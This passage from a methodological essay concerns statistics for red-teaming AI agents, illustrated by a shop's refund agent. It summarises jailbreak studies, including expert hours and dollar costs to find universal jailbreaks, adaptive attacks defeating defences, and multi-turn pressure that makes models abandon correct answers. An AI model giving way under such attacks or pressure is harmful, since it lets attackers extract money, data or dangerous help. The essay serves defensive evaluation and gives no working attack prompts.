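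The proposal could still help the shop plan its tests. If a third of real tickets belong to kinds with fewer than five test examples each, a good overall score provides little evidence about whether the agent handles that third well.

### Attackers who search differently

All of these calculations assume that future inputs will come from the same process as the tests. Kaur points out that without this assumption, a test in which no attack succeeds puts no limit on an attacker's success rate, because the model may fail only on inputs that the attacker favours and testers almost never sample.

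GPT-5 Mini resisted all of AgentDojo's static attacks but not Nasr and colleagues' adaptive search. More failed static attacks of the same kind would have lowered the upper bound on their success rate, but that bound would have been no more relevant to the adaptive search.

*Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) limits its estimate of remaining risk to attackers who have no more resources than the tester and no better a fuzzer. If an Android app fails only when the battery is low, and the fuzzer can't simulate a low battery, no number of inputs will reveal the failure. Similarly, testers who only write tickets can't establish anything about instructions hidden in product reviews.

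Even an attacker who starts with the same method may not keep the same success rate. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) studies fuzzers that learn from earlier inputs. Their chance of finding a particular error rises over time, but ordinary estimates assume that it stays constant. The paper develops new estimators that account for this rise, but they are designed for a known kind of fuzzer, not for a person who may think of an entirely new approach.

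It would help to know how closely test attacks resemble real ones. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the prompts were about three times as similar to one another as to the queries. But the queries came mostly from ordinary users, so the comparison doesn't show whether the prompts resemble real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

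### What a clean result does support

If no attack succeeds, that is good evidence against a high success rate for attackers like the testers. The strength of the evidence depends on whether the testers would have breached a weak system. If a team that breaches 90% of weak systems and 10% of acceptable ones fails against the refund agent, the odds that the agent is weak fall by a factor of nine. Kaur calculates that a passive benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts with no harmful response to provide as much evidence that the harm rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%. If the team also breaches 85% of acceptable systems, its failure reduces the odds by a factor of only 1.5.

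The shop can partly measure the testers' ability by having them attack the copy without safeguards, which it already needs as a baseline. If they rarely get any money from that copy, their failure against the real agent is little evidence that the agent is secure. If they usually do, that failure is more convincing, though a single weakness in the real agent may be much harder to find than those in the copy.

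Developers seldom publish enough for outsiders to make such judgements. In a preliminary review of nine public documents about leading models, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with the exact numbers of failures and trials. None of the documents gave the information about correlated trials that readers would need to interpret the results.

If all 60 of its testers fail, the shop could fairly report:

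> None of 60 independent testers obtained money from this version of the agent in eight hours. With 95% confidence, an attacker with the same skills, access and budget has less than a 4.9% chance of doing so.

This supports the shop's original claim and rules out an agent that one in ten such attackers could rob. But losses could still be frequent. If 4.9% of attackers succeed, 20 independent attackers a year would have a 63% chance of at least one success.

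Customers' addresses need a much stricter bound. To be 95% confident that the chance of any of 20 attackers obtaining an address is below 5%, the shop would need about 1,170 testers to try and all fail. It would be far more practical to restrict the agent's access to the database and have somebody inspect the code that enforces the restriction.

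## Measuring the effort and cost of a breach

An attack success rate counts a refund that a tester gets in ten minutes the same as one that takes seven hours. The difference matters to the shop because its claim sets a budget of eight hours, while some real attackers will give up after one hour and others will continue for thirty. If testers record how long each breach took, the shop can estimate how often those attackers would succeed.

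Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live after a diagnosis, also works for attacks with very little change.

### Campaigns that end without a breach

The survival function S(e) is the probability that a campaign spends effort e without a breach. Littlewood and colleagues wrote it as R(e) in 1993. The hazard h(e) is the rate of breaches per unit of effort among campaigns that have reached effort e without a breach. If the hazard is a constant λ, then S(e) = exp(−λe) and the mean effort to breach is 1/λ.

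Suppose five testers each attack an early version of the refund agent for up to ten hours. Three get money, after 2, 5 and 8 hours. The other two stop at ten hours with nothing. Statisticians call these two observations right-censored, because the effort to breach is more than ten hours by an unknown amount.

With a constant hazard, a breach at time t contributes λ exp(−λt) to the likelihood of the data. An unbroken campaign contributes exp(−10λ), the chance of lasting ten hours. Multiplying all five gives λ³ exp(−35λ), where 35 is the total number of hours worked. This is largest when λ = 3/35, so

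mean effort to breach = 35/3 ≈ 11.7 hours,

or the total effort divided by the number of breaches.

If the shop drops the unbroken campaigns, it gets 15/3 = 5 hours, less than half the correct estimate, because it excludes the two campaigns in which the agent did best. The error grows as the agent improves. Suppose that 57 of the 60 testers in the shop's main trial fail for the full eight hours and the other three succeed after 2, 5 and 8 hours. Dropping the failures still gives 5 hours, but the correct estimate is 471/3, or 157 hours.

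The Kaplan–Meier estimate of the survival function makes no assumption about the shape of the hazard. At each breach, it multiplies the current estimate by the share of remaining campaigns that continued past that point without a breach. For the five testers, these shares are 4/5, 3/4 and 2/3, and the result is fairly close to the estimate that assumes a constant hazard.

| Effort | Surviving, Kaplan–Meier | Surviving, constant hazard |
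|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 80% | 84% |
| 5 hours | 60% | 65% |
| 8 hours | 40% | 50% |
| 10 hours | 40% | 42% |

With only five campaigns, the 95% confidence interval for the mean is wide, running from roughly 4 to 57 hours. The mean also depends on what would have happened after the tenth hour, which nobody observed. If the last two testers would never have succeeded, the true mean is infinite. The median is safer, since it requires only that half the campaigns end in a breach. It is about 8 hours by either method.

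If a tester gives up after three hours because breaking the agent looks hopeless, the calculation will probably overstate the hazard, because it assumes that this tester had the same chance of success in the fourth hour as those who continued. Stopping at a limit the shop set in advance doesn't cause this bias. The shop should fix the time budget beforehand and pay testers to use all of it.

### When a constant hazard is implausible

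A constant hazard means that an attacker who has failed for nine hours is just as likely to succeed in the tenth as in the first. This assumption is reasonable for a program that tries random variations of one attack without learning from its failures. As Littlewood and colleagues pointed out, it is much less reasonable for people, whose hazard can rise as they learn or fall as they run out of good ideas. Their hazard may also drop to almost zero if the shop blocks their accounts.

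The average hazard can also fall even if no individual attacker's chances change. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and breach the agent at a constant rate of once per 5 hours, while the other half are unskilled and do so at a constant rate of once per 50 hours. The average hazard starts at 0.11 breaches per hour. After ten hours, 86% of the skilled attackers have succeeded, so most of those still trying are unskilled, and the average hazard is below 0.05. An analyst who saw only the average might wrongly conclude that attackers had run out of ideas.

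### The Chalmers experiments

In 1993 hardly anyone had data that could settle such questions. The pilot experiment that Littlewood and colleagues mentioned took place that February and March at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg. Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues believed it was the first of its kind (*Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting*, 1993).

In one experiment, final-year computer engineering students were invited to attack a network of 22 workstations and a file server while other people used it as normal. The students had ordinary accounts and physical access to the workstations, but not to the server. They were supposed to work alone and had to fill in a three-part report for every attack (before, during and after) and another report for every breach. Of the 22 students who came to the first briefing, 13 handed in at least one report. In seven weeks they produced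 37 attack reports and 25 breach reports, almost half of them in the first few days.

The network was easy to breach. All nine students who tried the most common method succeeded, and seven of them went on to take control of the server. About two-thirds of the methods were standard ones that the students mostly knew already. The system's owner hardly noticed the attacks and took only one action that was definitely a response to one. An owner's records may therefore miss most of the breaches that a study of effort needs to count.

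Effort was hard to measure. Some students reported only their time at the keyboard and left out planning. Others ran several attacks at once and couldn't divide their hours between them. One password-guessing program ran for about 24 hours on all 22 workstations, and its effort could be counted as the student's setup time, one day, or 528 machine-hours. Some attacks lay dormant until another user did something to trigger them, so their timing depended partly on other people's habits. The students also disagreed about what counted as a breach, and some lost interest once they controlled the server. Olovsson and colleagues concluded that the report totals meant little in themselves and that they didn't yet know how to combine skill, time and computing into one number.

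In one of the experiments that followed, described in *On the modelling of preventive security* (Gustafson, Jonsson and Olovsson, 1996), undergraduates attacked a network of personal computers. *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior* (Jonsson and Olovsson, 1997) uses data like these to propose that attacks go through three phases. Attackers rarely succeed in the learning phase, succeed much more often in the standard attack phase, and become less likely to succeed again in the innovative phase. The companion paper, *Security intrusion process* (1997), adds that a breach in the learning phase is mostly luck.

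Within the standard phase, the times between breaches seemed to follow an exponential distribution, which is what a constant hazard would produce. This supports borrowing methods from reliability engineering, but the evidence is modest. *A Quantitative Approach to Computer Security from a Dependability Perspective* (1996), a thesis based on two of the experiments, says only that such a distribution is "not improbable". A statistical test on a small sample will often fail to reject a wrong distribution. And if the three phases are real, the hazard rises and then falls over a whole campaign.

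The phases matter for the refund agent because the company can block standard attacks once it knows about them. After that, the effort needed for a breach depends on how long attackers take to invent a new attack, and data from the standard phase would underestimate that effort.

### Ten minutes and seven hours

Tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) show how large that difference might be. AISI timed its experts as they looked for universal jailbreaks, which are reusable attacks that work on most forbidden requests in a domain. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares the safeguards against biological misuse in two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the first and more than 7 hours to break the second, about 40 times as long. The expert used an already public vulnerability to break the first system but had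 to develop a new attack for the second.

The comparison is encouraging, but it appears to rest on one campaign per system. If both systems had the same constant chance of being breached per hour, the second would still take at least 42 times as long to breach as the first in about one pair of campaigns in 43. So the improvement is probably real, especially as the second system needed a new kind of attack, but the true ratio could easily be 5 or 500. To estimate it more precisely, AISI would need several experts, working separately, to attack each system.

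AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. None of these searches was a censored observation, in which the experts give up before succeeding. The jailbreaks obtained information almost as accurate as a similar model would give without safeguards. Seven hours is therefore how long the second system delayed an expert.

The increase also doesn't apply to all systems or all kinds of misuse. Biological misuse is among the best defended categories, and AISI often found systems much easier to break in others. Basic jailbreaks that anyone can find still worked on some recent systems. Systems with downloadable weights are particularly hard to defend, because users can cheaply remove the training to refuse and switch off any separate filters. More capable models weren't reliably harder to attack. In data from a public contest, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation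 in robustness.

An estimate of actual harm based on these times could be too high or too low. AISI expects a novice to need far longer than an expert to develop such an attack. It also warns that even when a model answers, the answer may be inaccurate or a novice may be unable to use it.

### Measuring effort in dollars

Expert hours are expensive to collect, so FAR.AI automated the search and measured its cost. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) assembled 67 jailbreak techniques, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. Most were adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. In July 2026 the researchers tried 1,000 random combinations on four leading models, plus 500 that experts had steered towards promising techniques.

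The harmful requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than 75% of the requests in at least one domain.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost to find one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
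| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The first two costs are calculated in much the same way as the 35/3 hours for the refund agent. A random search finds a universal jailbreak about once in 16 attacks on Grok 4.5 and once in 56 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and each attack costs a few dollars. The Gemini estimate is based on only 18 successes, so from sampling error alone, the cost could be anywhere from about $180 to $440. Timm and colleagues say that other ways of calculating the costs change the amounts but not the ranking.

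For the two strongest models, the whole search ended without finding a universal jailbreak, so the observation is censored. If one exists among these combinations, the $14,000 is a statistical lower bound on what an attacker would probably have to spend to find it with this kind of search. More random searching won't help if none of the combinations works.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, calls the results "a floor, not a clean bill of health". FAR.AI held back some attacks. It also assumes the attacker already has its toolkit, so its figures exclude the labour of building one and aren't market prices for a jailbreak.

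The experiment's most important omission is adaptive attacks. In Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's Adam Gleave was explicit that this was not the hardest possible test. Adaptive attacks broke most of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues tried, so $14,000 could be far more than a skilled attacker would need to spend to breach Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but this experiment can't show whether it is.

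The announcement also overstates one result by saying that $58 was enough for an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every domain tested. In the technical report, an attack only had to succeed in one domain, and even the expert-guided attacks produced no universal jailbreak for biology on that model. Most of the jailbreaks from random search worked in a single domain.

Cognitive Revolution describes the dollar costs as credits for using the models, so a developer that doubled its prices would make its model look about twice as secure. Pricing doesn't affect the number of attacks needed, and readers should look at both measures.

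FAR.AI plans to add new models as they appear. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* already covers models from November 2026, but it reports the chance of a break within one attempt. For help with chemical weapons, that chance was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. Estimating effort from these rates requires knowing how much the chance of success varies between goals.

### Conversations that wear a model down

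The effort of arguing with the refund agent can be counted in messages. In *Time-to-Inconsistency*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025) used survival analysis to study how language models respond to such pressure. They put 700 questions from 39 academic subjects to nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. When a model answered correctly, it faced up to eight follow-up messages designed to change its answer, for example by misleading it, appealing to emotion or claiming that experts disagreed. The researchers treated the first inconsistent answer as the event and censored conversations that reached the eighth message without one.

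With effort in whole turns, the hazard h(t) is the chance that the model gives way at turn t, given that it has held out until then. The survival function is the product of the chances of holding out:

S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t)).

If the hazard were 10% at every turn, for instance, 43% of conversations would survive all eight.

Li and colleagues compared several ways of predicting when a model would give way, using 36,951 turns of conversation. A Cox model assumes that each circumstance, such as the subject of the question, multiplies the hazard by the same factor at every turn. An accelerated failure time model assumes that it stretches or shrinks the time to failure:

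log T = μ + σε,

where μ depends on the circumstances, ε is random variation and σ sets its size. If some circumstance halves the time to failure, a conversation that would have lasted six turns lasts three.

The accelerated failure time models predicted survival much better than the Cox models, with an average squared error of about 0.18 compared with 0.34, although both ranked conversations by risk about equally well. An abrupt change between one message and the next was the strongest warning sign, multiplying GPT-4o's hazard by about 4.7 in the Cox model. This effect changed in size over the conversation, which violates the Cox model's assumption that effects stay fixed and is further evidence against treating the hazard as constant.

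Li and colleagues also report, less convincingly, that a larger total amount of change over a conversation protects the model, perhaps because the model adapts. But this total can only grow as a conversation continues, so conversations that last longer without a failure will tend to have higher totals even if change has no protective effect. The paper also describes the quarter of conversations with the highest totals as failing sooner than the rest, which seems to contradict the finding.

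Li and colleagues also turned the predictions into an alarm. In 140 test conversations, it went off before the failure in 76% of the conversations where the model failed, typically two turns ahead. It also went off in 19% of the conversations where the model did not fail. The shop could use a similar alarm to pass a difficult customer to an employee. However, they ran theirs only on finished conversations, and a model that abandons a correct answer about biology is only loosely comparable to an agent that pays out money.

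### Failure times for image classifiers

Meyers (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, applies the same family of models to image classifiers, such as one that might check the shop's photos of broken vases. Here a program carries out the attacks. Meyers aims to predict how long a classifier will survive them, so that developers can reject a vulnerable design early, and calls the resulting metric the Training Rate and Survival Heuristic.

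In *A Cost-Aware Approach to Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks*, Meyers, Saleh Sedghpour and colleagues (2024) attacked a reference classifier to make it fail. They used accelerated failure time models to estimate the effects of the hardware, the number of images processed at once, the number of passes through the training data and test-set accuracy. They also searched automatically for settings that made the classifier robust and quick to run. More powerful graphics processors shortened training, but the extra cost and electricity use far outweighed the small gain in accuracy. According to the thesis, cheap, low-precision hardware could improve robustness without reducing accuracy.

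Meyers also found that attack programs can often generate adversarial images in linear time, meaning the work grows only in proportion to the size of the task. This gives attackers a computational advantage over defenders.

Effort is much easier to define in these experiments than it was at Chalmers, because the attacks are run by programs rather than by people, who can plan outside recorded hours or forget to fill in a form. However, the results apply only to the particular attack programs used. They can help in choosing between two photo classifiers, but they don't predict how long a person would take to persuade a language model to issue a refund.

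### Skill, reuse and cheaper attacks

The hours spent on a breach are hard to interpret without knowing the attacker's skill. In FAR.AI's test, 6% of random attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of expert-guided ones. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 2% and 46%. The experts mostly exploited the same weaknesses as the random search, but would have needed only one or two attempts to find a jailbreak, while the search needed 16 for Grok and 56 for Gemini. The $58 and $278 costs therefore apply to an attacker who has a toolkit but no expert judgement.

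The shop can't remove differences in skill, but it could ask testers about their experience beforehand and estimate a separate survival function for each experience level, so that novices aren't averaged with experts. Experience is only a rough guide to ability, as Olovsson and colleagues recognised, so the spread within each level is also worth reporting.

Reuse causes a bigger problem, because effort to breach covers only the first use of an attack. Suppose attackers need 11.7 hours on average to find a way into the refund agent and value their time at $20 an hour. The search costs about $234, which is more than a single $200 refund would bring in. If the same trick then works again in two minutes, ten refunds cost the attacker about $24 each. If the attacker posts the trick on a fraud forum, others can use it without paying for the search.

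AISI's two measurements differ in this way. The first expert needed only ten minutes because someone else had already found and published the vulnerability. The seven hours for the second system include inventing an attack, and someone given that attack might also have needed only minutes.

Developers can make a published attack less useful by patching their models against it. Timm and colleagues adapted public jailbreaks because they expected developers to have blocked the exact wording of the best-known ones. They found that the underlying techniques often still worked in a new form. For models with downloadable weights, even the exact wording may keep working indefinitely, since the developer can't change copies that other people hold.

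A test report should therefore give the effort to find an attack and the effort to repeat it as two separate figures. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum wants to grade jailbreaks by how much capability they unlock, how widely they work and how easy they are to deploy, much as security teams already score software vulnerabilities. The grade for ease of deployment would be close to the second figure, the effort to repeat an attack. It would distinguish a trick that anyone can paste into a ticket from one that needs an expert every time.

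An estimate of the effort a breach takes can also become outdated as tools get cheaper, even if the system stays the same. If an expert charges $150 an hour, a seven-hour search costs $1,050. If an AI model can do the same search for $50, the cost of a breach falls by 95%. OpenAI's GPT-Red already automates work of this kind, and FAR.AI's toolkit ran several hundred thousand prompts without anyone having to write each one.

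The student who left a password-guessing program running on 22 workstations raised the same difficulty in 1993. Nobody has found a convincing way to add a person's hours to a machine's, so testers should report them separately, along with the money spent, the tools used and the date. For the refund agent, they should also repeat some campaigns with the best attack tools available, even if the first testers worked by hand.

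## Deciding on deployment and keeping the evidence current

The shop now has to decide whether the refund agent may handle real money. The shop's results come from different tests and depend on different assumptions. An assurance case combines these results in one written argument, so that anyone who disagrees with the decision can find the step they reject.

In *A Direct Path to Dependable Software*, Jackson (2009) requires the case for a system's dependability to be complete, with every unjustified assumption listed, and auditable, meaning an independent outsider can check it with much less effort than it took to build. Jackson wants the evidence to be about the system itself. Developers often cite the good practices they followed, but hardly any data show how much those practices reduce failures.

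### From a vague claim to a testable one

Dong and colleagues provide a template for a safety case for machine learning components. It starts with the claim that a system is acceptably safe. Nobody can test that directly, so they replace it with the claim that the system meets a list of safety requirements. This replacement is open to dispute, so they add a side-claim that a system meeting every requirement would be safe enough. The side-claim needs its own evidence.

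They then use a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine to make the system fail, to turn a limit for the whole system into limits for its parts. At the shop, an unauthorised refund occurs if the agent pays one by itself or if an employee approves one. If the shop accepts a total risk of 5%, it might allow 4% for the first route and 1% for the second. At the bottom of the tree, a statistical upper bound on each component's failure probability supports the claim about that component. Dong and colleagues list seven assumptions behind their own bound, including that the errors in its many estimates are independent, so a reviewer can challenge each assumption separately.

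The case also has to justify the limit in its top-level claim. Dong and colleagues describe several principles that regulators use. UK law requires risks to be as low as reasonably practicable, and French railway law requires a new system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones. For many learning systems, they think the most promising standard is average human performance. The shop could apply this by having experts try to trick the employees who handle refunds now. If the experts succeeded in a quarter of their attempts, a 5% limit for the agent would be strict.

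The number must also be one that somebody can demonstrate. Jackson recalls that the US Federal Aviation Administration once specified three seconds of downtime a year for an air traffic control system, although collecting the data to support such a claim would have taken ten years. The agency later changed the figure to five minutes.

### A case for the refund agent

Suppose the shop settles on this claim:

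> An outsider with 20 hours of expert effort has at most a 5% chance of causing an unauthorised refund.

This is stricter than its earlier claim, which allowed attackers eight hours and a 10% chance of success. The table lists each step of the argument with a doubt that would defeat it.

| Step in the argument | Evidence | Doubt that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The claim covers the losses that matter | Failure mode analysis | Attackers can get store credit or free replacements, which the test ignores |
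| The testers are as capable as real attackers | Their experience, and their success against a copy without safeguards | Most of them fail against that copy too |
| The campaigns are independent | Separate copies and accounts, and no contact between testers | Several testers relied on the same tool or forum post |
| No campaign produced an unauthorised refund | Comparison of every payment with the order records | The comparison misses false refunds that an employee planted as a check |
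| The shop will run the system that testers attacked | Record of the model version, prompts, tools, filters and limits | The provider changes the model without changing its name |

Reviewers can investigate the entries in the last column. If nobody can say what would defeat a step, Herley's objection to unfalsifiable claims applies to that step.

The order of the tests also matters. The shop first measures the baseline on ordinary tickets, then tests the safeguards on shared attacks. Next, adaptive testers attack early versions while the company makes repairs. The company then stops changing the system, and new testers begin the campaigns that count towards the claim.

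### Fifty-nine campaigns

At 95% confidence, the claim needs 59 independent campaigns without a breach, or 1,180 hours of work, because 59 is the smallest number n for which 0.95^n is below 5%. A plan that tolerates one breach needs

0.95^n + n × 0.05 × 0.95^(n−1) ≤ 0.05,

which requires 93 campaigns, or 1,860 hours.

The longer plan is less likely to reject a good agent:

| True chance of a breach per campaign | Passes with no breach in 59 | Passes with at most one in 93 |
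|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 74% | 92% |
| 1% | 55% | 76% |
| 2% | 30% | 44% |
| 5% | 4.8% | 5.0% |

An agent five times better than the claim requires would still fail the shorter test 45% of the time, so a company that trusts its product might prefer to pay for the longer test of 93 campaigns.

The shop has to choose a plan before testing starts. Suppose it plans 59 campaigns, sees one breach and then decides to continue to 93. An agent with a true breach rate of 5% then has two ways to pass, which raises its chance of passing to 7.5%. If the money runs out after 40 campaigns without a breach, the shop can still report a result, but the upper bound on the breach rate is 7.2% rather than 5%.

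Running more campaigns doesn't guarantee more independent results. Twelve experts could run 60 campaigns, five each. But if an expert who fails once always fails again, the shop has only 12 independent results and a bound of 22%. It should hire as many people as it can and keep them from sharing ideas until the end. Testers who all use the same AI model to invent attacks may also miss the same ones, even if they never speak to each other.

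After a breach and a repair, the count returns to zero, but a shop that restarts often enough will still eventually pass by luck. If the repairs achieve nothing and the true breach rate stays at 5%, each new series has a 4.8% chance of being clean, and there is a 39% chance that at least one of ten is clean. The shop should limit the number of restarts in advance or require a longer clean series after each one.

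Jackson supports the second option. To claim a failure rate of one input in 1,000 with 99% confidence, a developer needs about 5,000 tests if none of them reveals a bug. After finding 10 bugs, the developer needs nearly 20,000 further tests without a failure. Jackson treats the discovery of bugs as evidence that more remain, although many programmers feel more confident after removing ten.

At $150 an hour, 1,180 hours of expert work cost $177,000, the same as 885 refunds at the $200 limit. One shop would be unlikely to spend that much just to protect refunds. A company that sells the agent to hundreds of shops could spread the cost, but some of the evidence would not carry over because the shops have different tools and policies.

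### Limiting the damage instead

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that most companies should put other measures ahead of making the model itself robust. They compare an ordinary model with a robust one that is less accurate on normal inputs. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, z the accuracy that the robust model gives up, and p the share of inputs that are attacks. An ordinary error costs c_n and an error caused by an attack costs c_a. The two models are equally good when

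c_n(1 − p)(1 − A) + c_a p = (1 − A + z) × [c_n(1 − p) + c_a p].

The left side of the equation describes the ordinary model, which makes its usual errors and also fails on every attack. The right side describes the robust model, which handles attacks as well as other inputs but is less accurate on ordinary inputs. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, the equation reduces to z = Ap. For a model with 95% accuracy and attacks on 1% of inputs, robustness is worthwhile only if it lowers accuracy by less than 0.95 percentage points. If failing on an attack is ten times as harmful as an ordinary error, the limit rises to about 8.7 points.

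This leaves out the cost of training. Raff and colleagues say that a robust model can easily take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing to train. They recommend cheaper measures for most companies:

- Require users to register, for example with a credit card.
- Add rules written by people.
- Retrain regularly, so that attackers' methods expire.
- Check a random sample of decisions.

Raff and colleagues include among their cases a Chinese government tax office that used face recognition to validate invoices. Attackers used stolen photographs and deepfakes to obtain $77 million. The researchers suggest having people register in person and receive a cryptographic key, rather than building a better face recogniser.

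The same reasoning applies to the shop. Suppose 20 capable attackers arrive each year and 5% of them succeed, so the shop expects one breach a year. If the successful attacker can repeat the attack a hundred times in an afternoon, the shop loses $20,000. If the payment tool stops automatically once the agent has paid $1,000 in a day for goods that the warehouse hasn't received, the loss is at most $1,000. Halving the chance of a breach instead would still leave an expected loss of $10,000 a year, and demonstrating the improvement would take 119 campaigns without a breach.

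### Reasons to measure the model anyway

The comparison treats p, the share of attacks, as fixed, but attackers choose targets where attacks work. If the agent is easy to deceive, someone will share that on a fraud forum and p will rise. Because p depends partly on how robust the agent is, the shop can't estimate p without knowing the agent's robustness.

The paper also predates most deployments of language model agents. It deals mainly with classifiers, and its optimistic conclusions rest partly on experiments in which attackers with imperfect knowledge of an image model succeeded at most 33% of the time. An attacker can target an agent without any mathematics, for example by writing a persuasive ticket. Since the paper was published, participants in public contests have hijacked agents tens of thousands of times.

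Limits on damage also have gaps. A cap on refunds does not protect a customer whose address the agent has disclosed. An attacker could also trigger the automatic stop to delay refunds to honest customers.

Raff and colleagues make exceptions for governments, banks and companies whose models become part of other companies' products, and want them to take robustness seriously. The last group includes the company that sells the refund agent. They also expect attacks on models to become the easiest way into a business as it fixes its other weaknesses, so robustness belongs at least in its long-term plans.

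More recent advice combines the two approaches. Princeton University researchers, writing to NIST in March 2026, distinguish between augmentation, where a person approves an agent's output before it takes effect, and automation, where the output is the final action. An agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable if it works alone. The researchers want reliability thresholds to depend on the use, so a chatbot that handles money would face a higher threshold than an internal research assistant. They also consider being able to undo actions especially important for automation. Pan and colleagues would require human approval for irreversible actions until the controls have been shown to work in deployment.

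The shop could follow this advice by launching in stages. Employees might approve every refund at first, then only those above $50, and later only those above $200. At each stage, the number of refunds that employees reject would help the shop decide whether to give the agent more authority. The limits on damage protect the shop if the agent is less reliable than the measurements suggested.

### Incidents need a denominator

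Suppose the shop finds three wrong refunds in March and five in April. If the agent handled 60,000 tickets in March and 120,000 in April, the rate fell from 5.0 to 4.2 per 100,000 tickets. With so few incidents, the change could easily be chance. When incident reports lack a measure of exposure, Pan and colleagues use them only to classify causes, not to calculate rates. They consider the lack of field records that include exposure a bigger obstacle for researchers than any lack of statistical methods.

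The breach rate is measured against the attackers' effort, most of which the shop never sees. The shop can pay for a few attack campaigns of known length every month, so that it has a record of the hours spent on at least some of the attacks.

The numerator is unreliable too. Jackson cites an estimate that people report only about one in 40 medical device failures. The random checks that Raff and colleagues recommend would help, because they don't depend on anybody noticing a problem. If an employee examines 200 randomly chosen refunds a week for ten weeks and finds nothing wrong, the shop can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.15% of refunds in that period were wrong. This assumes the employee recognises a wrong refund when examining one.

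Engineers handle incidents with a failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system. Staff record each failure, look for its cause, correct it and check that the correction worked. For AI agents, Pan and colleagues propose linking each record to the system version, the information the agent retrieved, the tools it used, any changes to its memory, the permissions it checked and the final effect. The shop could also use these records to calculate how long it takes to detect and contain a failure, and what share of unsafe actions its controls stop before money moves.

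### Reliability growth in self-driving cars

A reliability growth model estimates whether repairs are making failures rarer. A simple version assumes that the failure rate changes by the same proportion each month:

expected failures in month t = exposure × exp(α + βt).

If β is negative, the system is improving. For β = −0.072, the rate falls by about 7% a month, or roughly four-fifths over two years.

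Pan and colleagues fitted this model to their Californian self-driving records of 479 disengagements by four companies, using miles driven as the exposure. The intervals in the table follow from their standard errors.

| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Monthly change in rate | 95% interval | Dispersion φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2.1% | −5% to +1% | 2.03 |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7.0% | −9% to −5% | 1.09 |
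| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −13.6% | −20% to −6% | 2.99 |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +0.8% | −4% to +5% | 1.12 |

The last column gives φ, a measure of overdispersion. If disengagements occurred independently at the rate the model predicts, the monthly counts would follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean, and φ would be about 1. The variance was about twice that large for Waymo and three times for Pony AI. Error bars that ignore this are too narrow, so Pan and colleagues multiplied the standard errors by √φ, which is about 1.4 for Waymo and 1.7 for Pony AI.

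The correction matters most for Waymo, whose estimated improvement was 1.9 standard errors from zero before it and only 1.3 after. Pan and colleagues conclude that it is better to keep monitoring than to report progress. The improvements at Cruise and Pony AI remain clear. Pony AI improved steeply, but its rate over the whole period was still 2.7 times Waymo's, so steeper improvement doesn't mean greater reliability.

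Wider error bars don't explain why the counts vary. A company may have changed its routes or the cars in its fleet, and the monthly totals don't show differences between individual cars. Zoox's result is also uncertain because its cars drove only about 98,000 miles, compared with 2.7 million for Waymo's.

Breaches at the shop would probably be even more clustered, because one trick posted on a forum can lead to a dozen breaches in a weekend. If φ were 3, the shop would need about three times as much data for the same precision.

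### When growth models mislead

A falling curve means that recorded failures have become rarer, which can happen even if the agent hasn't improved. Customers may send fewer odd tickets after Christmas, or the employee who caught wrong refunds may have left. A growth model also assumes that the past trend will continue, but a single bad repair can end that trend.

Attackers cause a deeper problem because they invent new tricks. Suppose one trick accounts for most of the breaches in the spring. The company blocks it, breaches fall to almost nothing by July, and the fitted curve predicts almost none by the end of the year. In September somebody invents a new trick, and the breach rate returns to its old level. The curve had measured the decline of one attack, so it contained no information about when the next would appear.

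Replaying a blocked attack, like running any fixed list of attacks, doesn't show how hard it is to find another way in. Suppose there were 20 equally accessible ways into the agent, and attackers needed 50 hours on average to find one. Closing one of the 20 would raise that average to only about 53 hours.

Growth models can still help track improvement against a specified kind of attack. Pan and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers repeatedly attacked an image classifier with altered pictures while retraining it. The growth model tracked the failures better when it included the size of the alterations and the mix of attacks. The classifier's accuracy sometimes fell before it recovered, so a team that looked only at the final score would have missed those drops. The result applies only to the kinds of attack and sizes of alteration that the researchers chose.

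### Retesting after changes

Each repair or model update produces a system that nobody has tested in full. Princeton's researchers recommend regular re-evaluation because they found that newer models are not always more reliable. How much testing to repeat depends on what changed. After a correction to a page about gift cards, it may be enough to retest with some ordinary gift card tickets. A new tool gives attackers a new route, so it needs its own failure analysis and campaigns. A new model can change the agent's behaviour on any ticket.

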